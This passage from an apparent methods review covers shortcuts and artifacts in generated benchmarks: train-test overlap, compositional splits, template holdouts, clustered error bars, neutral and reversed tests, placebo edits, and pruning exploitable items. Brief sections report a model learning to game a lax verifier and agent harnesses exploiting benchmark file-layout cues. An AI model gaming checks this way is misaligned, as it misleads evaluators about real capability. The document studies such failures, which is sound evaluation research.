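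A model that answered only memorised path-finding items correctly would score about 80% on that task. The position questions have yes-or-no answers, so memorising 23.2% of them and guessing the rest would give about 23.2 + 76.8/2 = 61.6%. The best model of the time solved both tasks almost perfectly, so memorisation can't explain its whole score, especially on positions, but most of its path-finding score isn't evidence of reasoning.

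Shi and colleagues built StepGame with a much larger space of possible items. Each story gives k spatial relations among k + 1 entities, which the generator draws from a list of 26, and the question asks how two of them are placed. Before choosing the wording, the generator can produce 10,400 different items with one relation and about 24 million with two. If all N possible items are equally likely, the expected share of test items that also occur among n training items is

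1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/N).

With 10,000 training items, this is 62% for one relation and 0.04% for two. Crowd workers supplied StepGame's varied wording, which makes exact repeats even rarer. The measured overlap was 1.09%.

But these figures count items as different when only the names differ. For stories with two relations, there are 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 ways to choose the names. Dividing 24 million by that leaves 1,536 different structures, and 10,000 random training items would contain all but about 0.15% of them. A test set can therefore share almost no text with the training set even though almost all of its structures appear there, so a designer should report both kinds of overlap.

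### New combinations of familiar parts

A model may have learned every value in a test item and still fail because those values never appeared together in training. Johnson and colleagues tested this with two versions of CLEVR. In the first, all cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. In the second, cubes and cylinders swapped colours. Spheres could have any of the eight colours in both versions.

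They trained models on the first version and tested them on both. On questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder, their best model scored 85% with the familiar combinations and 51% after the swap. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed, so the new pictures were not harder in general. A model that always named one of the colours that shape had in training would have scored 0% after the swap. The best model must have used the colour in the picture about half of the time, but the shape still biased many of its answers towards the wrong set of colours.

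The same model's accuracy at identifying the material of cubes and cylinders fell only from 90% to 81%. Training had included metal and rubber objects of every shape and colour, so neither shape nor colour predicted the material.

CLEVR's test swaps one pair of attributes. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) generalizes this approach to items that a generator builds from many rules. It calls the individual rules atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. If the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the test questions could be "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combine the same parts in new ways.

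To measure how much two sets differ, let p be the share of a given atom or compound in training and q its share in the test. The divergence is

D = 1 − Σ p^α · q^(1−α),

where the sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5, which penalises any difference in frequency. For compounds they set it to 0.1, so that what matters most is whether the compound occurs in training at all. A compound with 10% of the test and 1% of the training data adds 0.079 to the sum when α is 0.1, close to the 0.1 it would add if it were equally common in both. When α is 0.5, it adds only 0.032.

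They then looked for splits with the largest possible compound divergence and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 generated questions about films, people and companies, with matching database queries. The generator records which rules it used for each question, so both divergences are easy to compute.

| How the split divides CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
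|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| New query patterns in the test | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| By query length | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| Maximum compound divergence | 0.020 | 0.69 to 0.71 |

The second row is close to a template holdout. No query pattern in the test occurs in training, yet by this measure the split barely differs from a random one. CFQ has tens of thousands of patterns, so almost every held-out pattern has very similar ones in training. On one of the maximum-divergence splits, the three neural networks that Keysers and colleagues tested scored only 29% to 37%. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, and *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same decline for networks designed to recombine familiar parts.

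A designer can build such a split with a simple search, which *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) describes for data that people wrote:

1. Split the items at random.
2. Swap items between the two sides until every atom occurs in training.
3. Keep swapping pairs of items that raise the compound divergence without removing an atom from training.
4. Stop when no such pair is left.

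The resulting split is close to a worst case, so scores on it shouldn't be used to predict everyday accuracy. The search can also change other properties of the data, such as query length. In CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, the ratio of average query lengths between the two sides ranges from 0.73 to 0.84, and this difference may account for some of the errors.

### Held-out wordings, patterns and rules

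A developer who has only a few templates can hold out each one in turn. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) does this for a small network that writes plain-English explanations of machine-checked proofs about financial procedures. The proofs fall into 12 categories, each with four explanation templates. A second network tries to reconstruct the proof record from the explanation, and the explanation counts as sound if the reconstruction contains no wrong facts. Soundness was 90.0% when all the templates were available in training. It fell to 82.4% when training used three templates per category and testing used the fourth, averaged over the four choices of held-out template.

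Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the network learned more than the templates. But the test is weaker than it sounds, because the templates supply the wording of the model explanations, not the input. According to the paper's description of the scoring, the network reads a proof record, writes its own explanation, and is never given the held-out wording. The drop of 7.6 points may therefore come from training on three wordings instead of four. Drops in individual categories ranged from 3 to 11 points, but with 35 test items per category, those differences could easily be due to chance.

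*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) splits its generated stories by motif, the pattern of evidence behind a story. In these stories, a model has to estimate unknown quantities, such as an athlete's strength, from a few results. One motif is a player who wins consistently but loses one match. Splitting by motif keeps a model from reusing what it learned about a pattern in training, which it could do if the stories were split only by names or paraphrases.

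They measured the error on new questions about training stories, on stories with new motifs, and on stories from a new field, healthcare. The fine-tuned models did best on the familiar stories but also clearly beat the original models on the other two sets. Reporting all three results shows where the gain shrinks. Some of the gain may still be superficial, because every story has the same four kinds of question and the model gives its estimates on a scale from 0 to 100, so it could improve on any motif by learning what typical answers look like.

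*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) gives a model descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and the model has to find the rule that separates them, such as "the train has a yellow car". No rule in the test occurs in training, but this raises the same problem as masking in SQL. A model that has learned to look for a distinctive colour can find both "the train has a yellow car" and "the train has a red car", although they are different rules. A stricter split would mask the colours and keep all rules of that form on one side.

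### How many templates a score depends on

Items from one template, like questions about one scene, are not independent. Suppose a model answers 100 items from each of ten held-out templates and gets 98, 95, 93, 90, 88, 84, 76, 62, 48 and 26 of them right. Its accuracy is 76%. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 1000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points,

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 79%.

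The developer probably wants to know how the model would do on other similar templates, and the test includes only ten. The model's scores on these ten have a standard deviation of 23.6 points, so the standard error of the average is 23.6/√10 ≈ 7.5 points. With ten values, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction, from about 59% to 93%. The 1,000 items therefore estimate performance on new templates about as precisely as 33 independent items would.

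Adding items to the same ten templates barely reduces the standard error. Even a million items per template would reduce it only from 7.5 points to 7.4. Spreading the original 1,000 items over a hundred similar templates, ten per template, would reduce it to about 2.6.

When templates have different numbers of items, a developer can use the clustered standard error that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for related questions. The developer subtracts the overall accuracy from each item's score, sums the results within each template, squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of items. The clustered standard error was three times the usual one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.1 times the usual one on RACE-H, another reading test.

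In the ten-template example, Miller's formula gives 7.1 points, slightly less than 7.5. *GYROval* (2026) warns that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and gives about 50 as the usual minimum. The library described in *evalci* uses a bootstrap instead. It draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. With ten templates, that also gives about 7.1 points. For such cases, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own accuracy, scattered around an overall value.

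The wide interval applies to claims about new templates. If only these ten templates matter, the only uncertainty comes from the choice of items within them, and the standard error is a little over one point. Comparisons between models can also be precise. Suppose a second model gets 2, 4, 3, 5, 1, 6, 2, 4, 3 and 0 fewer items right on the ten templates. The average difference is 3 points with a standard error of only 0.6, because the same templates are hard for both models.

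Holding out more templates makes the score more precise, but someone has to write them, and each one reserved for testing makes the training data less varied. Developers also need a separate set of templates for tuning. If they tune on the test templates, as many did with VQA-CP's test set, the score no longer measures how well the model handles new templates. Holding out each template in turn makes better use of a small collection but requires training the model several times.

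### Artifacts that all the templates share

A template holdout can expose only patterns that differ between templates. In the warehouse puzzles, one routine adds the distractors to every question, so the middle number is a good guess whatever the template. A model that learned this pattern in training would score equally well on new items and on new templates. A developer comparing the two scores would see no drop and might conclude that the model had generalised perfectly.

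The majority vote in RAVEN likewise works for any rule in the grid, including rules the model has never met.

Even a split by hidden rule leaves such regularities in place. SLR uses one program to produce both sides of the split. With its optional mirror sampling, the program makes a westbound train for each eastbound one, identical except for the facts that the rule depends on. Whatever the rule is, a model can look for two nearly identical trains and note what differs. This is a sensible way to reason about such pairs, but a model that depends on it will struggle with unpaired trains.

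Partial-input probes can show which patterns a holdout blocks. The developer trains the probe on items from the training templates with part of each item removed, then tests it on new items from those templates and on items from the held-out ones, reduced in the same way. Suppose chance is 25% and a probe that sees only the answer options scores 60% on new items from the training templates. If it scores 25% on the held-out templates, the patterns it learned are specific to the training templates, and the holdout blocks them. If it still scores 60%, both sets of templates share the patterns, and the developer has to repair the sampler or the distractor routine.

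A test from a second generator can reveal more, as it did in the experiment with BERT, because a different program generates answers and distractors differently. It can still miss patterns that both generators share, such as the link between the number of rules and the answer in those logic puzzles.

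## Checking whether a model relies on an available pattern

Hypothesis-only models do well on SNLI, but they are separate models trained without the premise. As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out, their scores don't show whether a model with the full input uses the same cues.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested a full-input model directly. They took 300 SNLI items that a simple model had labelled correctly, kept each hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise puts the girl in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, while the new one puts her in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same label as before.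 RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained on ordinary SNLI data, labelled 73% of the rewritten items correctly, compared with 91% on the normal test. It therefore used the premise most of the time, despite the cues in its training data. The cues may explain some of the 18-point drop, but the rewritten items may also be harder.

### Neutralising and reversing the pattern

Deleting information, as Clarke and colleagues did with CLadder's causal graphs, can make a question unanswerable. It is better to change only the pattern and keep the task the same. Suppose a yes-or-no version of the warehouse puzzles asks whether more than 50 crates remain on Friday. Because of how the generator picks templates, 90% of the questions that begin "Are there" have the answer "yes", and 90% of those that begin "Does it hold" have the answer "no". A designer can make two more versions of the test by changing only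 these opening words, so that they point to the right answer 50% of the time in a neutral version and 10% of the time in a reversed one.

If a model follows the wording on a share r of the questions and solves the rest with accuracy a, its score is

r · q + (1 − r) · a,

where q is the share of questions whose wording points to the right answer. The score falls by 0.4r from the original to the neutral version and by 0.8r from the original to the reversed one. A model that follows the wording on a quarter of the questions loses 10 points in the first case and 20 in the second, so reversing the pattern makes reliance easier to detect. A score well below 50% on the reversed version is especially strong evidence, because a model that merely can't solve the puzzles would score about 50%.

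### Comparing models trained on different data

As with held-out templates, the changed questions may simply be harder, so a designer needs to compare the model with a second one trained on the same amount of neutralised data. The scores in this table are invented.

| Training data | Neutral test | Reversed test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 60% | 18 points |
| Neutralised | 76% | 70% | 6 points |

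The best measure of the first model's reliance on the pattern is the difference between the two drops, 18 − 6 = 12 points. The 18-point drop alone overstates the reliance, since the second model had no pattern to learn and still lost 6 points. Comparing only the reversed scores gives 10 points, which is too low because the first model scored 2 points higher on the neutral test.

This difference measures how much more a model relies on the pattern after training on the original data than after training on the neutralised data. It doesn't show whether the model already relied on the pattern before either kind of training. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, with and without fine-tuning. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a mathematics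 problem was correct, and each solution ended with a user's opinion of it. In the shortcut training data, the opinion "incorrect" accompanied 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. In the other task, the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals in the shortcut training data were men.

The results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive item, such as a correct solution, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the model usually scores the negative item higher.

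| Task and fine-tuning data | Original pattern | Neutral | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, none | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |
| Mathematics, shortcut | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
| Mathematics, neutral | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.688 |
| Occupation, none | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Occupation, shortcut | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| Occupation, neutral | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

In the occupation task, the models barely used gender until they trained on the shortcut data. In the mathematics task, they already followed the user's opinion before fine-tuning. Training on neutral data almost eliminated that habit (third row), so a researcher who compared only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that the shortcut data did little harm.

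A model that relies on a shortcut may still have the skill. When Matton and colleagues averaged each shortcut-trained model's predictions over all three possible opinions (correct, incorrect and unsure), the AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.700, about the same as for the models trained on neutral data.

Changing the reward can also show whether training causes a shortcut. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two identical models on SLR's train puzzles with different checkers, one of which accepted a list of individual trains instead of a rule. Only the model trained with that checker increasingly gave answers that failed once the trains were renamed.

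### Adding a placebo change

Almost any edit changes some of a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. Because a harmless edit had about the same effect, the first figure does not show gender bias on its own.

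A placebo edit, such as a paraphrase, should change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. On one type of question, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when one altered 60%. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, this time using paraphrases matched in size to the edits. In only 5 of 120 tests was the effect significantly larger than that of paraphrasing. They caution that the other results show only that the effects were indistinguishable from those of a paraphrase, and the study had just 100 patient descriptions.

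They also checked that their method could detect a real effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller of two models changed 87% of its answers.

Counting changed answers can miss a small but consistent effect. In biographies of professors and nurses, making the person female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" by about 0.5 (a reduction of about 39% in the odds). Yet its answers changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. A designer should therefore record the model's probabilities, where available, and check whether they move towards the answer the artifact predicts. In the warehouse puzzles, a suitable placebo would leave the opening words alone and change a similar number of words that don't predict the answer, for example by replacing "lorry" with "van".

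### An audit of data for reinforcement learning

GooseReason-0.7M contains 700,000 generated questions about mathematics, code and science for reinforcement learning, where a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Its generator removes a passage from a real document and uses a language model to write wrong replacements. Only the correct option is original text, so a model could learn to recognise that text instead of reasoning.

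Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, began by measuring how well a classifier could tell correct options from distractors using five features that ignore meaning: the share of rare words, the variation in word length, the variation in sentence length, the variety of characters, and the mix of parts of speech. Its AUROC was 0.562 over 315,499 options, so it would rank a random correct option above a random distractor 56.2% of the time. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, picking the highest-scoring of four options would be right about 31% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

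The AUROC was 0.584 for mathematics and 0.583 for science, but 0.416 for code. Xin inspected ten code questions and found that the distractors were copies of the correct code with a single change, such as "<" replaced by ">". This explains why the five features are of little use for code, but it also suggests another shortcut. If the distractors change different parts of the code, a majority vote on each part finds the correct option, as in RAVEN. A classifier that scores each option separately can't detect this shortcut.

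To see whether a model would use the original text as a cue, Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original data and another on a control set. In the control set, a different language model had paraphrased every mathematics and science option and restyled every code option. Xin then tested both copies on 900 new questions in three versions: original, neutral (all options rewritten) and reversed (one original distractor put back among the rewritten options).

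| Training data | Original test | Neutral test | Reversed test | Gap, neutral minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Control | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

The gap was slightly smaller for the model trained on the original data, so there is no sign that this data made the model rely more on the artifact. Xin concludes that the model did not use the detectable artifact within this training budget.

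The evidence for that conclusion is weak. All the neutral and reversed scores are below 0.25, the score expected from random guessing. In mathematics, the model trained on the original data scored only 0.103 on the neutral test. Many answers may have been invalid, perhaps because of the 16-token limit on each response. When a model gets so few answers right, a misleading option can't lower its score much. Sixty training steps may also have been too few for the model to learn either the skill or the shortcut.

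The test was also too small to rule out a modest effect. If the four neutral and reversed scores are independent, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about −6 to +5 points. Always following the classifier would raise a guesser's score by only about 6 points. Using the same questions throughout could narrow the interval, but the interval also leaves out variation between training runs, and Xin trained each model only once.

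The reversed version is also flawed because a language model wrote the distractor that Xin put back, so it has the features of a wrong answer in the original data. A learned preference for human text would not clearly lead a model to choose this distractor and might even lead the model to avoid it. A proper reversal would pair a machine-written correct option with a human-written wrong one.

Zhang (2026) reports a more informative null result on a related question in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, using either the usual tests, which accept some wrong programs, or a larger set. Before training, Zhang decided that a difference of less than 1.5 points would be unimportant. Across five 400-step runs with each set, models trained with the larger set scored an average of 0.20 points higher on new tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75.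 The faulty tests therefore did little harm at this scale, though larger models or longer training could change the result.

### Shortcuts in automatically improved agents

An AI agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Some developers let a coding agent rewrite the harness to raise a benchmark score without changing the model. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) tests whether the improved harnesses come to depend on how a benchmark arranges its files. A rule such as "open files with short names first" can work on held-out tasks too, so testing on them doesn't expose it.

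Syn-Ledger is a generated set of 320 arithmetic tasks. Each task has twelve documents, two of which contain the necessary numbers. Five features help to locate these two: a short filename, a shallow folder, a high search rank, a position early in the file, and a table format. Each feature is present in seven-eighths of the necessary documents and half of the others. About 26% of documents with short filenames are therefore necessary, compared with 5% of those with long filenames.

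In the neutral version, every combination of the five features is equally common among necessary and unnecessary documents. The questions, records and answers stay the same. The table gives per cent accuracy on 208 tasks that were not used to improve the harnesses, and gains in percentage points over the initial harness.

| Harness | Original | Neutral | Gain on original | Gain on neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
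| Initial | 81.9 | 15.2 | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 82.1 | 19.9 | +0.2 | +4.6 |
| HarnessCompass | 80.4 | 14.7 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 | +11.7 | +3.0 |
| CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 | +5.3 | +23.1 |

HarnessEvolve, an existing method, lost 8.7 points of its gain when the features stopped being useful (95% interval: 2.4 to 14.9). As in the invented example, this loss is a difference between two differences, with the initial harness as the control. The other two existing methods, Meta-Harness and HarnessCompass, lost none of their gains, so automatic improvement doesn't always create this dependence.

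In CHASE, Zhu and colleagues' own method, one coding agent improves the harness while another looks for changes in how the tasks are presented that reduce the improvement. If the reduction also appears on fresh tasks, later versions of the harness are allowed to lose at most 5 points of their gain under that change. CHASE scored 6.4 points lower than HarnessEvolve on the original version but 20.0 points higher on the neutral version.

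Even before any automatic improvement, the initial harness's score also fell from 81.9% on the original version to 15.2% on the neutral one. Some of this drop may come from habits the model already had, but the neutral version also requires more work. The agent can open files only six times per task, and it sees three records each time. The necessary records are usually among the first three in the original version, but half of them are further down in the neutral version. The original's features save effort as well as giving hints.

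Subtracting the initial harness's score corrects for this only if the extra work lowers every harness's score by the same number of points, which is doubtful when the starting scores are so far apart. CHASE could gain at most 18.1 points on the original version but 84.8 on the neutral one, so its larger gain on the neutral version doesn't show that it doesn't rely on the features.

Zhu and colleagues also prepared five placebo changes, such as different line endings and trailing spaces, but used them only to check the benchmark's construction. Scoring the harnesses on these versions would show how much of the drop any change of format can cause.

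Zhu and colleagues tested an improved harness on OfficeQA, a set of questions about US government financial documents. It scored 8.2 points above the initial harness, but 5.1 points below it when the search tool returned the same text in a differently named field. They suspected that the improved harness relied on the usual position of units and notes near tables, but moving these as well didn't change its score any further. The experiment showed that the harness was sensitive to the output format, but not that it used the position of the units as a shortcut.

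## Removing exploitable items from a finished test set

A designer who finds a shortcut can usually correct the generator and produce a new test set, but this may be impractical if the generator is lost or the questions depend on data that are expensive to collect, such as annotated videos. Pruning, which means deleting the most exploitable items, needs only the existing test set. It also keeps older results usable, because anyone who saved a model's answers can rescore them on the remaining items. *SpatialDuet* (2026) rescored saved answers on 1,160 questions from the pruned version of VSI-Bench without running any model again.

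A designer could also rewrite the exploitable questions. Brown and colleagues chose to delete them because rewriting can introduce new biases that nobody has measured.

### Iterative Bias Pruning

Their method, Iterative Bias Pruning, uses the item scores from the Test-set Stress-Test. An item's score measures how strongly a blind probe trained on other items favours the correct answer. The designer sets a budget (the most items to remove), a batch size and a score threshold. The procedure is then:

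1. Score every remaining item with the blind probe.
2. Stop if no score is above the threshold.
3. Remove the highest-scoring batch, or a smaller one if the budget is nearly used up.
4. Return to step 1 unless the budget has run out.

The probe has to score the items again after each batch of removals because every removal changes which answers are easy to predict. The table compares removing 40 questions at once with removing 40 in batches of five, using an invented set of 100 counting questions whose answers are 2, 3 or 4. The probe in this example scores each question by how common its answer is.

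| Answer | Original | One pass | Batches of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Best constant guess | 50% | 50% | 33% |

A single pass removes only questions with the answer 2, so a guesser can switch to 3 and still score 50%. With rescoring, the procedure also starts removing questions with the answer 3 once they are as common as those with the answer 2. Smaller batches make the final mix of answers more even but require more training runs.

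### AFLite, the earlier method

Iterative Bias Pruning is based on AFLite, a filter that Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019). WinoGrande's questions ask which of two people or things fits a blank in a sentence. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 questions, set those aside, and used the model to turn each of the other 47,000 or so into a list of numbers. In each round, they trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 questions and tested each classifier on the rest. They then took the questions that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time and removed the 500 with the highest success rates. They stopped when fewer than 500 questions met the 75% threshold, which left 12,282 questions.

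*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested whether AFLite's repeated filtering matters. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, 62.6% after AFLite had filtered it, and 72.1% when the same number of items were removed in one pass. The single pass also used one model instead of an ensemble, so the repetition may not explain the whole difference.

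AFLite's classifiers use a summary of the complete item, so the filter can't distinguish a shortcut from an easy question. For example, it removed an SNLI item whose premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis, that a man smiles, validly follows. Human accuracy also fell after filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%. A blind probe is better suited to pruning a video benchmark, because a question it can reliably answer doesn't need the video.

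### Pruning VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so the gap between the two scores grew only from 10.8 to 12.4 points.

They then made VSI-Bench-Debiased in a pilot, using filters they wrote by hand for the different question types instead of the automated procedure. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%). The table gives the fine-tuned model's scores, and its last row can be calculated from the other two.

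| Questions | Number | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Kept | 2,362 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Removed | 2,768 | 64.3 | 55.5 | 8.8 |

The filters found questions that are easier to answer without the video. But the video still added almost 9 points on the removed questions, so the filters also discarded some useful evidence about vision. They also left some patterns behind. On the pruned set, fine-tuning still raised the score by 11.7 points without the video and by 17.4 points with it.

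The effect depends on the model. For Cambrian-S, a model specialised in spatial questions, the gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points. For five other models, it changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. Cambrian-S and the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B had by far the highest blind scores on the original set, so removing the predictable questions could lower their scores the most.

### Comparison with random removal

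A probe's score can fall after pruning even if the test set never had an exploitable pattern, so a lower score alone doesn't show that pruning worked. Suppose a probe guesses at random on 1,000 four-option questions and gets 250 right. If a designer removes 100 of those 250, the probe's score on the remaining questions falls to 150/900, or 16.7%.

A better check is to measure the gap between a different model's full and blind scores, and compare it with the gap after random removal at the same rate. Random removal leaves the patterns in place but shrinks the test equally, so it shows how much the gap can change by chance. The rate has to match because the gap varies more when fewer questions remain. Over ten random removals of 54% of VSI-Bench, the fine-tuned model's gap averaged 12.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.6. After the hand-written filters, the gap was 16.7 points, about seven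 standard deviations above that average.

Brown and colleagues also tried automated pruning with a random forest as the probe.

| How they chose the questions | Removed | Gap | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, ranked within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Automated, same share of every question type | 54.0% | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Automated, same shares as the hand-written filters | 54.0% | 14.5 and 14.7 | 12.4 |
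| Hand-written filters | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The first row is a real case of the false success described above. The average item score fell steadily during pruning, but the gap was almost the same as after random removal. In the third row, the procedure removed as many questions of each type as the hand-written filters did. Random removal at those rates left the gap at 12.4, so the changed mix of question types doesn't seem to explain why the gap widened. The hand-written filters still did better than the automated ones, perhaps because their designers knew which patterns to look for in each type.

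### A control on MMMU

If pruning works by removing learnable patterns, it should do little on a benchmark that has few. MMMU, the set of specialist questions with images, seems to have few, because the text-only probe gained far less from training on it than on VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues removed the 100 of its 900 questions on which the probe had gained most from training. The gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Over 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gap averaged 6.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6 and a range of 4.6 to 8.8. Pruning therefore had no clear effect beyond random removal.

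This is the expected result, but the control is weak. It removed only 11% of the questions, compared with 54% for VSI-Bench. The model it used also showed no wider gap on VSI-Bench-Debiased, where the gap went from 9.0 to 8.5. A fairer control would remove the same share of questions from MMMU and test a model that had trained on similar questions.

### What pruning costs

The hand-written filters changed the mix of questions considerably. These are some of the affected types:

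| Question type | Original | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative direction, easy | 217 | 2.3% | 212 |
| Relative direction, medium | 378 | 85.7% | 54 |
| Relative direction, hard | 373 | 68.9% | 116 |
| Object size | 953 | 63.0% | 353 |
| Room size | 288 | 30.6% | 200 |

Pruning raised the share of easy questions in the direction task from 22% to 55%. A model that gets 70% of the easy questions and 40% of the others right would see its direction score rise from 46.7% to 56.6% without having improved. *ReTAC* (2026), which tests a model on the pruned set, weights the eight tasks equally in the overall score. This corrects for changes in the number of questions per task, but not for the larger share of easy questions within the direction task.

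Removing questions also makes the scores less precise. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the overall score grows by about 47%. With 54 medium direction questions left, a score near 50% on them has a standard error of 6.8 points, up from 2.6.

Pruning can also raise the share of wrong reference answers. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, found doors and windows with physically implausible heights in the original data. A probe that predicts typical sizes will do badly on these questions, so a filter tends to keep them. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a filter removes 540 questions with correct answers, the error rate rises from 5% to 10.9%. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, observed a similar effect with AFLite, where filtering with a stronger model left a larger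 share of items on which human annotators had disagreed.

Removing one pattern can create another. "No" is a common word in SNLI's contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting all the contradictions that contain it would leave "no" mostly in the other two classes, so a model could use the word to rule out a contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead. AFLite also changed SNLI's label balance, leaving many more neutral items than contradictions.

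*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that adversarial filtering may remove all the questions that test a skill the task requires, if the filtering model already has that skill. The risk is greater with AFLite than with a blind probe, but a blind probe can also remove a skill from the test if the questions for that skill happen to have predictable answers.

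Which questions are removed also depends on the probe model. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only 59.7% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions stayed in the top 1,000, compared with about 21% expected by chance. They conclude that there is no single correct pruned set. The choice of probe can also affect which model appears best. Phang and colleagues filtered four test sets with each of 18 models and found that the rankings changed with the filter. Most models dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model as they did.

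### Interpreting a score on the pruned set

Brown and colleagues did not run the stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so nobody knows how much a probe trained on the remaining questions could learn. But some later papers treat the set as free of shortcuts. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its models scored only 6.3 points lower on it than on the original, and takes this as evidence of genuine spatial understanding. The drop alone can't show that, because the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B lost only 8.4 points even though its blind score on the original set had risen by 18.8. Blind scores for the *Ouroboros-Spatial* models on the pruned set would be much more informative.

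*SpatialDuet* makes a somewhat better argument. Its advantage over Cambrian-S-3B was about as large on the pruned questions as on the full test portion, so the removed questions don't account for it. But the paper says the shortcuts were removed, and the 11.7-point blind gain shows that some remain.

A designer can avoid some of these problems by keeping the exploitable questions in the test and reporting separate scores for them and for the rest. Gururangan and colleagues did this for SNLI, separating the items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right from the others. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, compared with 86.5% overall. Scores on the full test remain comparable with older results, and scores on the harder part show how well a model does where known shortcuts fail.

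The split will need updating as models improve, because a newer probe may be able to exploit a test that an older one could not. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that stronger models keep finding smaller correlations, and that removing all of them would also remove useful knowledge about the world. Losing some of that knowledge may be acceptable in a test of vision.

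When the source data are available, repair can do things that pruning can't. *ReSTI* (2026) corrects the questions in another video benchmark, STI-Bench, using the source annotations, then tests the new versions for shortcuts in the answer options. *ReVSI* rebuilds VSI-Bench with hand annotations of 381 scenes and newly generated questions. VST-7B-SFT, a model fine-tuned for spatial tasks, beat its base model by 32.6 points on VSI-Bench but by only 13.8 on the rebuilt version. Corrected answers and other changes may explain part of that difference. Rebuilding did not make every question type harder to guess. The score for a frequency-based guess fell from 62.1 to 52.2 on counting but rose from 32.0 to 40.1 on distances between objects.

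## Designing a generator that leaves fewer shortcuts

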